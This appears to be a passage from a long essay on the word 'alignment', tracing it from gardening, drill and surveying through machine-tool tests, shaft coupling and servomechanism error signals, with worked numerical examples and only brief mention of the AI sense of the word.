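# The word "alignment": from machine tools and control systems to artificial intelligence

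## What it means to call something aligned

Alignment is the arrangement of things along a line and, by extension, the agreement of one thing with another that serves as its standard. Soldiers and surveyors used the word in the eighteenth century. Engineers use it of machine parts and radio circuits, and since the mid-2010s researchers in artificial intelligence have used it for agreement between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. The linguist Mark Liberman, in *Alignment* (Language Log, 2025), counted it among the old words that have gained new meanings in recent decades.

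Three subjects are easy to confuse here: the history of the word "alignment", the history of the problem AI researchers now call by that name, and the likeness between a well-set machine and a well-behaved AI system. People worried about machines with the wrong goals before they called the problem alignment. Whether the likeness holds depends on how the two compare, not on the dates. Engineers used the word first, but that does not show that AI researchers got it from them.

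### From a gardener's string to a line of troops

"Align" comes from French *aligner*, which joins *à*, "to", and *ligne*, "line", from Latin *linea*. Merriam-Webster's *Align* dates the English verb to about 1693. That year John Evelyn published his translation of *The Complete Gardener*, a manual by La Quintinie, the director of the French king's gardens. Its glossary defines "to aline" as laying walls, rows of trees or the sides of beds even and straight, using lines tied to spikes in the ground or the wall. The men who did this work were called "aliners". Evelyn hoped English gardeners would "naturalize" both words, since they had no short way to express the meaning.

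The French of medieval England had a figurative and even moral use of *aligné* some five centuries before Evelyn's glossary. The Anglo-Norman Dictionary records the word for lower teeth that should be in line with the upper ones (about 1240), for a shapely young woman (about 1185), and in a late thirteenth-century phrase where it means good or worthy. The editors gloss a line about a traitor, from about 1170, as "true to character" in that entry and as in line with his family background in the companion entry *aliner*. Neither entry connects the figurative use with the later English senses. Middle English also had an adverb, *alīne*, meaning "in a straight line". The Middle English Dictionary cites it from a manuscript of Chaucer's treatise on the astrolabe, from about 1400, and the editors think that writers formed it on the model of "aright". Wiktionary also lists a verb, *alinen*, from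 a hunting book of 1410, where it refers to the mating of wolves.

Merriam-Webster's *Alignment* dates the noun to 1742, while Dictionary.com's *alignment* dates it to 1780–90. A single text probably explains the gap. The unsigned compilation *Alignment or alinement?* (2010) has one example from 1742, in a translation of the memoirs of the Paris Academy of Sciences, and then none until the 1780s. These examples come from a Google Books search, so they may not be the earliest uses. In a paper he presented in 1785, the geologist James Hutton wrote of the "alinement" of quartz crystals and added "if I may be allowed the expression", which suggests that he did not expect his audience to know the word.

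The army adopted the word. The same compilation lists it in William Dalrymple's *Tacticks* (1787), in David Dundas's book on infantry movements (1788) and in the cavalry regulations of 1795. Under the regulations, before the regiment arrives, the adjutant stands where its right flank is to rest and places a quartermaster beyond him on the same line. The regiment then marches into the line that the two men have fixed. Fixing the line first keeps small errors from adding up. If each of a hundred men only stood within an inch of level with his neighbour, the last man could stand 99 inches ahead of the first.

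Surveyors were using the word "alignment" in print by 1790. In 1787, British military engineers had measured a baseline of more than five miles across Romney Marsh, keeping a church spire at one end as the fixed point and shifting the seaward end until the line missed the ponds. They knew that straying from the line made the measured length too great, because a chain laid at an angle advances less than its full length along the line. A 100-foot chain whose far end sits one foot to the side advances only about 99.995 feet.

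The entry for *Alignment* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) lists the act of adjusting to a line, the state that results, and the line itself, especially an imaginary one that regulates a formation of troops. In engineering, the word also meant the ground plan of a railway, as distinct from its slopes. A search for early technical uses has to include the spelling "alinement", which many American publishers used from the 1890s onward. An 1896 American patent for a fire-alarm box, for example, describes a pin "in alinement with" a plunger.

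### State, relation and procedure

"The wheels are aligned" describes a state, "the front wheels are aligned with the rear ones" describes a relation between two things, and "the garage aligned the wheels" describes a procedure. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment* puts the procedure and the state into one definition, as the process of adjusting a mechanism and the condition of having its parts so adjusted. Either can occur without the other, since a new car may have aligned wheels that no garage has ever touched, and a careless mechanic can complete the procedure and leave the wheels crooked.

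The relation is the most basic of these. Someone who describes alignment as a state has usually left out what the thing is aligned with, because everyone present knows it. The Oxford Learner's Dictionaries include both things in their definition of *align*, which is to change something slightly so that it is in the correct relationship to something else, as when a country aligns its domestic prices with those in world markets. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) likewise treats alignment as a relation between an x and a y, so anyone who speaks of AI alignment needs to say what both are.

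As a procedure, alignment can have little to do with lines. Dictionary.com's definition of *align* includes adjusting a radio receiver's tuned circuits to improve its response over a band of frequencies. The American Heritage Dictionary's definition includes adjusting parts, such as the wheels of a truck, to produce a "proper" relationship or orientation, but it leaves open who decides what is proper.

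To align can also mean to take sides, as when a person aligns himself with protesters. Context does not always make clear to a later reader whether this sense or the physical one is meant. The historical dictionary entry *Aline* quotes an 1877 history of the Crimean War in which a British commander "consented to align with the French". The sentence is about the arrangement of troops, and the dictionary's editors file it under falling into line, though it sounds like diplomacy.

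### Five questions to ask of any alignment

A claim that something is aligned is complete only when it answers five questions.

1. What is aligned?
2. With what reference? The reference is the line, axis, signal or standard against which people judge the thing aligned or not.
3. How does anyone measure the departure from the reference?
4. What tolerance applies? The tolerance is the largest departure that people still accept.
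5. Which side do people adjust, the thing or the reference?

When a single number describes the thing, the first four answers can be written as one inequality. If *x* is the measured value, *r* the reference and *t* the tolerance, the thing counts as aligned when |*x* − *r*| ≤ *t*, meaning that the measurement is above or below the reference by no more than the tolerance. The misalignment is the difference *x* − *r*. Nearly every real object has some misalignment, and a small amount may be acceptable.

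Wheel alignment is an example. One reader of Liberman's post commented that alignment is something done to new tyres for an extra fee, and another correctly replied that the wheels are aligned, not the tyres. More exactly, a mechanic adjusts certain angles of the wheels, such as toe, the angle at which a wheel, seen from above, points inward or outward.

The reference for toe is the angle in the manufacturer's specification. The mechanic measures toe from a line along the car, but the specified angle is often not zero. Many cars run best with the front wheels pointing slightly inward, so wheels can be aligned without being parallel. To measure the departure, the mechanic fixes an instrument to the wheel, reads the angle and subtracts the specified one. In an invented example, the specification is 0.10 degrees inward with a tolerance of 0.05, and the instrument reads 0.22. The departure is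 0.12 degrees, more than twice the tolerance. The mechanic turns a threaded rod in the steering linkage until the reading is 0.13. The wheel is still 0.03 degrees off, but it is aligned because the departure is within the tolerance.

A mechanic aligns a car's wheels by adjusting them to a specification, but the manufacturer chose that specification and can change it. If the manufacturer found that the chosen angle wore out tyres and published a new one, cars set to the old angle could become misaligned without anyone adjusting their wheels. Calling the wheels aligned does not establish which specification is the right one to use.

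English grammar can also obscure which side moves. A writer quoted in *Aline*, from 1861, has the eye "align the sights and the bull's-eye", though the marksman moves only the rifle. French is stricter. The Office québécois de la langue française, Quebec's language authority, explains in *Différence entre aligner et enligner* that the figurative *aligner* means to make one thing conform to another and always takes *sur* ("on") before the thing that sets the standard. Its word-processing entry, *alignement*, defines the arrangement of lines of text by a "position de référence", usually the margin. A paragraph can therefore be aligned on the left and ragged on the right, so a reader told only that it is "aligned" does not know which side is meant.

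### Feedback loops and objective functions

The mechanic who measures, turns the rod and measures again is doing by hand what a feedback loop does in a machine. A loop has an input, which is the value somebody wants, and an output, which is the value the system produces. A sensor measures the output, the system compares it with the input, and the difference, called the error signal, drives a correction. If a heater's dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 16, the error is 4 degrees, so the heater runs. If each ten minutes of heating removes half of the remaining difference, the error falls to 2 degrees, then 1, then a half, and the heater eases off as the error shrinks. The correction has to reduce the error. If the heater were wired backwards, so that it cooled a cold room, the error would grow. If the sensor is slow, the heater keeps running after the room is warm enough. The loop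 also responds only to the difference between the dial and the thermometer. With the dial at 30, a working heater will make the room too hot, and with the thermometer beside a draughty window, it will overheat the room while the reading stays at 20.

An objective function, by contrast, is a formula that gives every possible result a number, and a controller or AI system built around it looks for the result with the highest or lowest number. Suppose a delivery firm wants its software to choose between two routes. One is 40 kilometres long and makes the van 6 minutes late; the other is 55 kilometres long and gets it there on time. If the firm tells the software to minimise kilometres plus minutes late, the scores are 46 and 55, and the software picks the short route. If the firm counts each minute of lateness five times, the scores become 70 and 55, and the software picks the long one. The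 software does the arithmetic correctly both times, but its choice changes because the firm changed the formula. An objective function need not contain a target value, although an engineer can build one from a target, for instance by having a machine minimise (*x* − *r*)², the square of its deviation from a reference. The system can fail by not finding the best score, or by finding the best score on a formula that leaves out something people care about.

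### How a word comes to a new field

A word can enter a new field because someone borrows it from another particular field, because people independently choose the same common metaphor, or because a group renames a problem it already has. Each of these leaves different documents behind.

Evelyn's glossary is about the best evidence of borrowing we could expect. He knew the French trade word, said what English lacked, and asked his readers to adopt it. The drill books are weaker evidence. Dundas printed *alignement* in its French spelling and used it alongside "point of appui", another French term, and words used together usually come from the same source. If AI researchers borrowed "alignment" from engineering, we would hope to find an early AI text that cites an engineering work for it, a letter or interview in which the person who introduced it remembers doing so, or a passage that adopts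 the ideas of tolerances and error signals along with the word. Liberman suspects that *Dungeons & Dragons* helped the word spread more widely. In that game, which dates from 1974, a character's alignment is a moral outlook such as lawful or chaotic. This would also be a borrowing and would need the same sort of proof.

The evidence is different when writers adopt a metaphor independently. Unconnected authors use the word without defining it or citing anyone, and general dictionaries already list the figurative sense. The medieval *aligné* shows that people could extend the idea of a straight line to a worthy person without help from engineers. Frequency also matters, because writers can pick up a common word from many places. Liberman compared Google's counts of research documents containing "alignment" with those containing the everyday word "results". He found about 19,000 for "alignment"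 and 200,000 for "results" in 1970–1974, and about 1.22 million and 760,000 in 2010–2014. These rough figures combine all senses of the word, but they make it harder to assume that a writer in the 2010s needed a special source.

Renaming is often the easiest kind of change to document. Doctors who wrote "tuberculosis" were discussing the same illness their predecessors had called "consumption", and a historian can show this by comparing the descriptions. The useful documents are those in which the same people describe the same problem under both names: a revised title, a glossary that lists the old term as a synonym, or, best of all, an announcement of the change. Such documents can date a new name very closely without showing where it came from, because a group may take the name from a neighbouring field or from everyday speech. The lack of a citation does not settle which, since few writers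 footnote a word they expect everyone to know.

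## Alignment in machine tools and rotating shafts

A lathe shapes metal by spinning a workpiece against a cutting tool. The finished part is straight only if the tool travels parallel to the axis around which the workpiece spins. Machine builders call this alignment. They have published alignment tests for more than a century, and these tests provide numerical answers to most of the five questions.

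### The lines of a lathe

The headstock, at the operator's left, holds the spindle, a hollow rotating shaft that grips and drives the work. A long iron bed runs from there to the other end of the machine. The carriage slides along guideways on the bed and carries the tool, and a cross slide on the carriage moves the tool towards or away from the work. The tailstock, at the far end, has a pointed centre that supports the end of a long workpiece.

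George Burley, who taught engineering at the University of Sheffield, listed seven conditions for an accurate lathe in *The Testing of Machine Tools* (1915). Most of them concern the alignment of the lathe's parts. The spindle axis must be parallel to the bed, both in height and from front to back. The tailstock axis must lie on the same line as the spindle axis, because axes that are parallel but a millimetre apart would still spoil the work. The cross slide must travel at right angles to the bed.

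The inspector starts with the bed, since most of the later measurements depend on it, and usually checks it with a spirit level. *The Selection and Acceptance Testing of Metal-Cutting Machine Tools* (1971), a guide for developing countries from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), recommends a level on which each division marks a slope of 0.02 mm per metre. A level placed crosswise at each end of the bed shows any twist, which would send the carriage along a twisted path, whereas an even slope would not affect a lathe's cutting. Iron beds are springy enough to twist on an uneven floor, so UNIDO tells the installer to restore the bed to the shape it had when the manufacturer tested it, which serves as the reference for this job.

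### Measuring with a test bar

An axis is an imaginary line, so the inspector cannot measure it directly and instead fits a test bar into the spindle. The bar is a smooth steel cylinder, ground as true as possible, with a tapered end that seats in the spindle's socket. Burley's bar extended about 12 inches (300 mm) from the spindle. The inspector sets a dial indicator against the bar, and the indicator's plunger moves a needle through levers or gears. The dial indicators Burley knew magnified movement 30 to 250 times, and each division represented a thousandth or half a thousandth of an inch.

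The inspector mounts the indicator on the carriage, or on a block that slides along the bed, and compares its readings near the two ends of the bar. Burley pointed out that an indicator on the carriage tests the bar against the path the carriage actually takes. An indicator on a block tests it against the guideways instead. In a well-built lathe, both tests give the same result.

The bar never sits perfectly in its socket, so the inspector takes each reading twice, turning the spindle half a turn in between, and uses the mean. The seating error turns with the spindle and changes sign, so it cancels in the mean, while any error in the direction of the spindle axis remains. In the following invented readings, a higher number means the bar is nearer the tool.

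| Place on the bar | First reading | After half a turn | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the spindle | 0.02 mm | 0.00 mm | 0.01 mm |
| 300 mm further out | 0.06 mm | 0.00 mm | 0.03 mm |

The spindle appears 0.04 mm out of parallel in the first set of readings and perfectly parallel in the second. Averaging the two sets gives the correct error, 0.02 mm in 300 mm.

### How a misaligned spindle turns a taper

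Suppose this lathe now turns a bar held only by the spindle. The bar spins around the spindle axis, and the tool moves with the carriage. Over 300 mm of travel, the axis comes 0.02 mm closer to the tool, so at the outer end the bar's radius is 0.02 mm smaller and its diameter 0.04 mm smaller. A bar that measures 40.00 mm across beside the headstock measures 39.96 mm at the other end. The angle between the spindle axis and the tool's path is less than four thousandths of a degree.

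The same error in the vertical direction would barely change the diameter. If the axis rises by 0.02 mm while the tool stays level, the tool touches the work slightly below its widest point. By Pythagoras, the radius grows by about *h*²/2*r*, where *h* is the height error and *r* the radius. With *h* at 0.02 mm and *r* at 20 mm, the diameter changes by about 0.00002 mm, which is 2,000 times less than in the sideways case. An inspector who reports only that a spindle is "0.02 mm out" therefore omits the direction of the error, which is what a turner most needs to know.

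A tailstock that sits to one side also produces a taper, for the same reason. To find the error, Burley fitted two plugs of identical diameter, one in each socket, and brought their ends together. If the axes coincide, a micrometer across the joint reads the diameter of one plug. If the plugs are 25.00 mm thick and the micrometer reads 25.03 mm, the axes are 0.03 mm apart in the direction measured.

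Builders sometimes aim for a value other than zero, as with the toe of a car's wheels. One firm in Burley's account let the test bar rise by 0.001 inch at its outer end and lean by the same amount towards the back. Some makers set the cross slide slightly off square so that a lathe facing the end of a workpiece left it hollow by about 0.002 inch, since a hollow face stands firmly on its rim and doesn't rock as a bulging one does. The fitter could set this angle by putting a slip of hard writing paper under one end of the gauge.

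### From Burley to the international test code

Finkelstein's *Prüfung der Arbeitsgenauigkeit von Werkzeugmaschinen* (1911), a 35-page German booklet, dealt with testing the working accuracy of machine tools before Burley wrote on the subject. Burley described the methods in great detail but had no common set of limits to offer. His model inspector's report has thirty entries, including whether the spindle is high or low at the front and how the centres line up, but it leaves the acceptable values to the firm. Those values varied; on the screw that drives the carriage for thread-cutting, one builder allowed an accumulated error of 0.01 inch in 8 feet, and another allowed much less.

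Georg Schlesinger had held the chair of machine tools at Berlin's technical university since 1904 and, according to Kauppinen (2005), in *Georg Schlesinger*, had written his doctoral thesis on tolerances in machine building. In 1927 he published acceptance tests, which a buyer uses to decide whether to take a delivered machine. The tests included tolerances, so buyer and maker could settle a dispute by looking up a figure. UNIDO estimated in 1971 that manufacturers had tested, built or rebuilt more than a million machines to his specifications.

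The story that the 1927 limits came out of a dispute between German makers and Soviet buyers remains hearsay without a contract, a letter or a recollection from the time to support it. Kauppinen mentions that Schlesinger travelled to the Soviet Union but does not mention a dispute. UNIDO's account of how the tests began does not mention one either, although its contributors were well placed to know of one. Three worked at a machine-tool institute in Moscow, and the fourth, Professor M. Kronenberg, was probably the Max Kronenberg whom Kauppinen names as another researcher the Nazis persecuted. These omissions do not disprove the story.

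The word "alignment" is less prominent in the German work than its later reputation suggests. The second edition, Schlesinger's *Prüfbuch für Werkzeugmaschinen* (1931), kept the original title, which refers to *Arbeitsgenauigkeit* ("working accuracy"), as its subtitle. The first English edition followed in 1932 as *Inspection Tests on Machine Tools*. By 1936 Schlesinger was living in Brussels, because the Nazis had barred him from teaching for being Jewish. That March the British Institution of Production Engineers published his *Machine tool tests and alignments* (1936), whose title uses the plural because a machine has several alignments. The journal followed it with 21 pages of debate among fifteen named speakers, the *Discussion on 'Machine tool tests and alignments' at the London Section* (1936), by Jenkins, Schlesinger and colleagues. Burley had written of an "alignment error" in 1915,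 so English-speaking engineers already had the word before Schlesinger used it.

National standards bodies took up the tests, and by 1937 an international federation was trying to reconcile the resulting standards. A UNIDO guide describes this as "aligning national standards to a common international standard", and also refers to the physical alignment of a spindle's bore with its axis of rotation.

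The federation's successor, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), issued a general test code in 1961 as Recommendation R 230. The code explained how to measure, and separate documents set the limits for particular machines, such as milling machines and lathes. It used "alignment" more narrowly than Burley, who had applied the word to a slot in a milling table that should be perpendicular to the spindle. UNIDO's list of checks, based largely on the code, treats "coincidence (or alignment)" as one item and parallelism and perpendicularity as others. The code is now a standard in several parts, and the third edition of the first part, ISO 230-1, appeared in 2012. According to its title, this part covers the geometric accuracy of machines only under no load or under quasi-static conditions, in which forces change too slowly to make the machine vibrate.

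The choice of tolerance depends partly on cost. UNIDO cites American experience that tightening a tolerance from 0.010 mm to 0.008 mm could raise the cost of making and assembling a machine by 15 to 20 per cent, while relaxing it to 0.0125 mm could lower the cost by 20 per cent.

Stubmandrel's *Dr Schlesinger's Limits*, a page by a hobby engineer, warns that some lathe owners mistake Schlesinger's tolerances for errors that a maker ought to build in. The page also objects to the phrase "built to Dr Schlesinger's limits", because the figures depend on what the machine is used for. A lathe may fail a test against the limits for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as a loose spindle, dirt between two surfaces or a flexible indicator mounting.

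### Measuring the machine or measuring its work

An inspector can also check alignment by machining and measuring a trial piece instead of using a test bar. In Burley's version for lathes, the operator takes a very light cut over two iron collars on a bar in the spindle, without resetting the tool between them. If the collars then have equal diameters, the carriage travels parallel to the spindle axis. The cut has to be light so that it leaves a smooth surface and hardly wears the tool, since a worn tool would leave the second collar larger. For similar reasons, UNIDO advises cutting trial pieces in strips rather than over their whole surface.

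A machine can pass the geometric tests and still turn out bad work, because the tests put little or no force on it, while cutting adds force, heat and vibration. For example, a perfectly aligned lathe may be turning a steel bar 25 mm thick that sticks out 300 mm without support. If the tool pushes the end of the bar sideways with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, the end bends by roughly 0.023 mm. That end comes out nearly 0.05 mm too thick, a slightly larger taper than the misaligned spindle produced. Burley therefore advised testing overhanging tables and arms under load. Heat acts more slowly, and UNIDO describes a test that compares the positions of the tool and workpiece before and after the machine has run idle for, say, three hours.

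The opposite result is also possible, because two errors can cancel. If the same thin bar is turned in the lathe whose spindle axis leans 0.02 mm towards the tool, the misalignment makes the outer end 0.04 mm thinner and the bending makes it about 0.047 mm thicker, so the diameters at the two ends agree to within 0.01 mm. The machine would pass a test that compared only the ends, but it would then cut a short, thick bar with nearly the full taper, because such a bar hardly bends. The thin bar would also be about 0.014 mm thinner halfway along than at the headstock, because the bending is much smaller there. A third collar in the middle, which Burley mentions for detecting a hollow or bulging profile, would show this difference.

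A trial piece also does not reveal errors in parts of the machine that are not used to cut it. Turning a bar held only in the spindle does not test the tailstock, and turning a short bar does not test the far end of the bed.

Burley relied mainly on measuring the machine. He argued that its accuracy depended "absolutely" on the accuracy of its parts, so the parts' accuracy was what had to be considered, and he preferred tests that gave a number to tests that gave only a pass or fail. But he did not treat trial cuts as a lesser method. He used them to check the movements of the carriage and cross slide, and his model report includes a boring test and a facing test. Schlesinger's preference is harder to establish. The tests for cylindrical grinding machines that UNIDO reprinted from the seventh English edition of his *Testing machine tools* (1966) use a mandrel and a dial gauge, and they specify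 the direction of a deviation as well as its size. For example, the free end of the mandrel in the work spindle must rise and must lean towards the grinding wheel. These tests show how he checked a grinder's geometry, but not whether he would have relied on the gauge or the workpiece if they had disagreed. UNIDO itself calls for both kinds of test.

Software has weakened Burley's assumption that no machine tool could produce work more accurate than itself. On many computer-controlled machines, a technician now measures the errors of the slides with a laser and loads a correction file into the controller, which shifts the tool to compensate. The slide stays as crooked as before, but the tool follows a straighter path. Builders still have to align the machine reasonably well by hand before the corrections can work.

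### Coupled shafts

A motor that drives a pump usually has its own shaft and bearings, and a coupling joins its shaft to the pump's. Here alignment means that the two centrelines form one straight line while the machine runs. (In a servomechanism, engineers also align shafts by making their angles of rotation agree.) Misaligned shafts can have parallel offset, where the centrelines run in the same direction a distance *e* apart, or angular misalignment, where they meet at an angle. Most real pairs of shafts have some of each. Burley drew the same distinction inside a lathe, where the axis of the socket could lie beside the spindle axis or at an angle to it.

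To measure the offset, a mechanic clamps a dial indicator to the motor shaft with its plunger on the rim of the pump's half of the coupling, and turns the shaft. The indicator circles the motor's centreline, while the rim is centred on the pump's. Suppose the pump's centreline is higher by *e*. At the top of the circle the rim is *e* closer to the indicator than it would be if the shafts were in line, and at the bottom it is *e* further away. The reading therefore changes from +*e* to −*e*, a total of 2*e*. A total of 0.10 mm means the centrelines are 0.05 mm apart.

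Burley applied the same rule to the turret lathe, which holds several tools in a revolving head. He took half the difference between the top and bottom readings as the vertical error, and half the difference between the front and back readings as the horizontal error. If these errors are 0.03 mm and 0.04 mm, the centrelines are 0.05 mm apart, again by Pythagoras. One check in ISO's 1970 recommendation for milling machines allows 0.03 mm between the spindle axis and the bore of a support, and the inspector has to halve the dial reading before comparing it with that limit. A reading of 0.05 mm therefore passes, but an inspector who forgot to halve it would reject the machine.

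The method has its own errors. If the bracket that holds the indicator droops by 0.02 mm under its own weight, a perfectly aligned pair of shafts gives a reading of 0.04 mm. An uneven rim also distorts the reading, unless the mechanic turns both shafts together so that the plunger stays on one spot. Burley did the same with a lathe's face plate that might not run true, turning the plate half a turn and taking the second reading at the same point on the metal.

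To measure the angle, the mechanic sets the plunger against the flat face of the coupling, near its edge. If the readings on opposite sides differ by 0.05 mm and the plunger traces a circle 100 mm across, the slope is 0.05/100, or 0.5 mm per metre. The error grows with distance, reaching 0.2 mm at the motor's rear feet, 400 mm behind the coupling. The mechanic corrects it by adding or removing thin metal strips under the feet, and usually moves the motor because pipes hold the pump in place.

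When a rigid coupling joins two misaligned shafts, its bolts pull both shafts into a shared curve, and the bearings supply the force that holds them there. The curve stays still while the shafts rotate through it, so each part of a shaft's surface stretches and compresses once per turn. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, that makes 180,000 cycles an hour, enough for a crack to start and grow. A flexible coupling bends in place of the shafts, but its rubber or thin metal parts heat up and fatigue, and some of the force still reaches the bearings. The standard estimate of a ball bearing's fatigue life falls with the cube of the load, so a 25% increase in load cuts the estimated life by about half.

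Shafts that are aligned when cold may go out of line as the machine warms up. Cast iron expands by roughly 0.011 mm per metre for each degree Celsius. If a pump's shaft sits 300 mm above its feet and the casing warms by 40 degrees, the shaft rises by about 0.13 mm, more than twice the offset in the example above. To allow for this, a mechanic sets the cold motor higher by the same amount, so that the two shafts line up once the pump is hot.

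## Alignment in servomechanisms, radio receivers and navigation

A servomechanism, or servo, is a feedback system that makes an output, usually a position, follow an input. Engineers call two shafts in a servo aligned when they stand at the same angle. The shafts need not meet at a coupling, as those of a motor and a pump do. On a warship, a gunner's handwheel and the gun may be a hundred metres apart, connected only by a cable. The difference between their angles is the misalignment, and it supplies the signal that drives the motor turning the gun.

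The word "servo" comes from French. According to Owen, in *Origins of the Servo-Motor* (1996), the engineer J. M. Farcot used *servo-moteur*, or "slave motor", in 1868 for the engines that steered ships. Nearly a century later, engineers still disagreed about what counted as a servomechanism. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Servomechanisms, Section 2, Measurement and Signal Converters* (1965) notes that some included any system with a feedback loop, even an amplifier, while others included only systems whose output is a mechanical position.

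### One cycle of a position servo

Suppose a radar aerial points at 20 degrees and an operator turns a handwheel to 30 degrees. The handwheel's shaft, the input, turns the rotor of a synchro transmitter, which is a small rotary transformer. Alternating current in a coil on the rotor induces voltages in three fixed coils spaced 120 degrees apart around it. These voltages depend on the rotor's angle. Wires carry them to the fixed coils of a second synchro, the control transformer, where they recreate a magnetic field at 30 degrees. The control transformer's rotor turns with the aerial, so it is still at 20 degrees.

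The control transformer is the error detector. Its rotor produces a voltage proportional to the sine of the angle between the two rotor positions. If the maximum voltage is 57.3 volts, an error of 1 degree gives 1 volt and an error of 10 degrees gives 9.95 volts. The phase of the voltage shows the direction of the error, because the voltage alternates either in step with the power supply or exactly opposite to it. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a motor turns the output shaft and the aerial towards 30 degrees. When the aerial reaches 29 degrees, the signal has fallen to 1 volt, and at 30 degrees it is zero.

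The sine of 180 degrees is also zero, so the signal also vanishes when the aerial points exactly backwards. The U.S. Army Signal School's *Special Text 11-674* (1960) explains that a servo drives towards one of these two positions and away from the other. Even a very slight movement away from the backward position produces a signal that turns the aerial further from it, until the aerial reaches the correct angle.

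A heavy aerial keeps moving after its signal disappears. It swings past 30 degrees, the signal returns with the opposite phase, and the motor pulls the aerial back. Engineers call this swinging "hunting", and without friction or some other damping it would continue indefinitely. They express damping as a ratio, where 1 is just enough to prevent overshoot. *Control Systems*, a chapter of a radar manual for the British armed forces, gives the common range as 0.6 to 0.8, which allows a slight overshoot so that the load gets into place sooner. At 0.7, a sudden order to move 10 degrees makes the aerial overshoot by about half a degree.

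Friction also causes problems when the input moves very slowly. Carney's *Differential servo control* (1956), a patent for the Collins Radio company, describes how the motor stands still until the error voltage is large enough to overcome static friction, then jumps to the right position and stops again, so the output moves in steps. Carney's remedy was to drive the load with two motors through a differential gear. Both motors could keep running while the load stood still, because the load turned only when their speeds differed.

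A servo's dead space is the range in which it does not respond. In the Signal School's example, the load can shift 0.02 inch either way before the servo acts, so the dead space is 0.04 inch. The tolerance is a separate quantity because it depends on the accuracy users need, which may be much finer or much coarser than 0.02 inch.

### "Correspondence", "lag" and "misalignment"

In 1908 General Electric assigned Edward Hewlett to find a way to control the locks of the Panama Canal from a central point. A wrong movement might have ruptured a lock, so the operators needed to know the true position of the distant equipment. Hewlett revived an old patent by Joseph Michalke for a synchro, which the company came to call by the trade name Selsyn. He used the word "correspondence" for agreement between the desired and the actual position. Owen calls the language obsolete but thinks any modern engineer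 would recognise a "lack of correspondence" as the error signal.

In 1965 the Army Materiel Command still wrote of "correspondence" between the angles shown at the two ends of a synchro system. NEETS's *Principles of Synchros, Servos, and Gyros*, a US Navy training module, also applies the word to servos that control speed. The meaning shifts there, because a speed servo "at correspondence" still has an error signal. That signal is the difference between the ordered and measured speeds, and if it were zero, nothing would keep the motor turning.

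The meaning of "lag" also changed. In 1910 Hewlett wrote that the actual position lags behind the desired one, meaning that it arrives later. Owen warns that engineers now usually use the word for the way a circuit responds to different frequencies. Carney kept closer to the older meaning and defined the "lag-angle" as the angle between the input and output shafts, which is zero when the shafts "are aligned" and the motor is off. In his patent, the error voltage is a separate quantity that grows with the lag-angle. By contrast, the Signal School used "error signal" for the difference between the load's actual and ordered positions, whether in electrical, mechanical or hydraulic form.

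The British manual *Control Systems* uses "misalignment" mainly for instruments that show an operator whether two distant shafts agree. Such an instrument must usually show the size and direction of any "misalignment". The manual also warns that when one transmitter drives several pointers, a "misaligned" pointer can draw currents that pull the others out of place. It defines servos as "error-actuated" and calls the difference between input and output the "error" throughout the mathematics. It adds that the instruments that show misalignment can be adapted to detect a servo's error, so the two words can refer to the same angle. A British engineer of the valve era could therefore call the difference a misalignment, but one manual is not enough to show that this was standard usage in the 1940s and 1950s.

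Russian control engineers call the difference *rassoglasovanie*, which is formed from a word for agreement or coordination with a prefix that reverses it, and does not refer to a line. Translators can render it as "error", "mismatch" or "misalignment", so when "misalignment" appears in an English version of a Soviet textbook, it reflects the translator's choice more than the Russian term.

The British manual also calls a system "self-aligning" if it can recover by itself after its transmitting and receiving ends fall out of step. The M-type system it describes is not self-aligning. A rotating switch energises coils at the receiving end one after another, and the receiver's rotor follows in jumps. If the rotor falls out of step, it can settle in another position that is just as stable as the right one, and will then follow every movement from the wrong starting point. A simple selsyn has only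 one stable position for each input, so it returns to the right one.

Selsyns can acquire the same weakness when designers gear them for greater accuracy. The Army Materiel Command describes synchros geared to turn 36 times for each turn of the main shaft. An error of 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) in the synchro then becomes about 17 seconds of arc at the load, not counting errors in the gears. But the synchros now agree equally well at 36 positions of the load, only one of which is right. Designers usually solve this by adding a second set of synchros that turn once per turn of the shaft. The slow set takes control when the error is large and brings the load near the right position, and the fast set then makes the fine correction.

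### The lag behind a turning input

A servo that follows a moving input usually runs a little behind it, even when every part works as intended. The amount is easy to calculate if the motor turns the load at a speed proportional to the error. Let *e* be the error in degrees, *K* the velocity constant, which gives the load's speed for each degree of error, and *Ω* the speed of the input in degrees per second. The error grows as the input moves ahead and shrinks as the load catches up, so

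rate of change of *e* = *Ω* − *Ke*.

At first the load is still and the error grows. The growing error makes the load turn faster, until it moves at the same speed as the input. The error then stops changing, which means that *Ke* = *Ω*, and the steady lag is

*e* = *Ω*/*K*.

If the input turns at 10 degrees a second and the constant is 100 per second, the lag is 0.1 degree. The lag stays at this value because the load would fall further behind if the lag were smaller and catch up if it were larger. After a start from rest, the lag reaches 99 per cent of this value within a twentieth of a second. For a radar following an aircraft 20 kilometres away, 0.1 degree is about 35 metres.

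*Control Systems* explains the same result through friction. The motor needs a signal to produce the torque that overcomes friction and turns the load, and that signal comes from the error. The manual quotes the velocity lag coefficient, which is the lag per unit of speed, or the reciprocal of the velocity constant. In the example above, the coefficient is 0.01 second, so the load is where the input was 0.01 second earlier. The manual also gives a measured lag of about 1 degree at 20 degrees a second for the magslip receiver, a small synchro that moves a light pointer without a servo. Its coefficient is therefore about 0.05 second, five times that of the example.

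Even a stationary load may have a steady error if something pushes on it, because the motor pushes back only when there is an error. The torque required to produce a given error is called the servo's stiffness. If a steady wind exerts 50 newton-metres on an aerial and the stiffness is 500 newton-metres per degree, the aerial settles 0.1 degree away from the ordered position.

More amplification reduces both errors but makes the servo swing more. In the manual's equations for a simple servo, four times the amplification cuts the lag to a quarter but halves the damping ratio. If the ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the overshoot after a sudden order rises from about 5 per cent of the movement to about 31 per cent. Adding friction to stop the swinging increases the lag again. The Signal School therefore recommended as little friction as possible and damping that responds to how fast the error is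 changing, because such damping adds no lag at a steady speed.

Another method, integral control, adds a signal that builds up while an error remains. Once this stored signal is enough to keep the motor at the right speed, the error can fall to zero. An input that speeds up or slows down will still leave a lag, because the stored signal has to keep changing. The engineer's objective for the controller determines which of these errors to reduce and how much swinging or wasted power to accept in return.

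### A detector with a false zero

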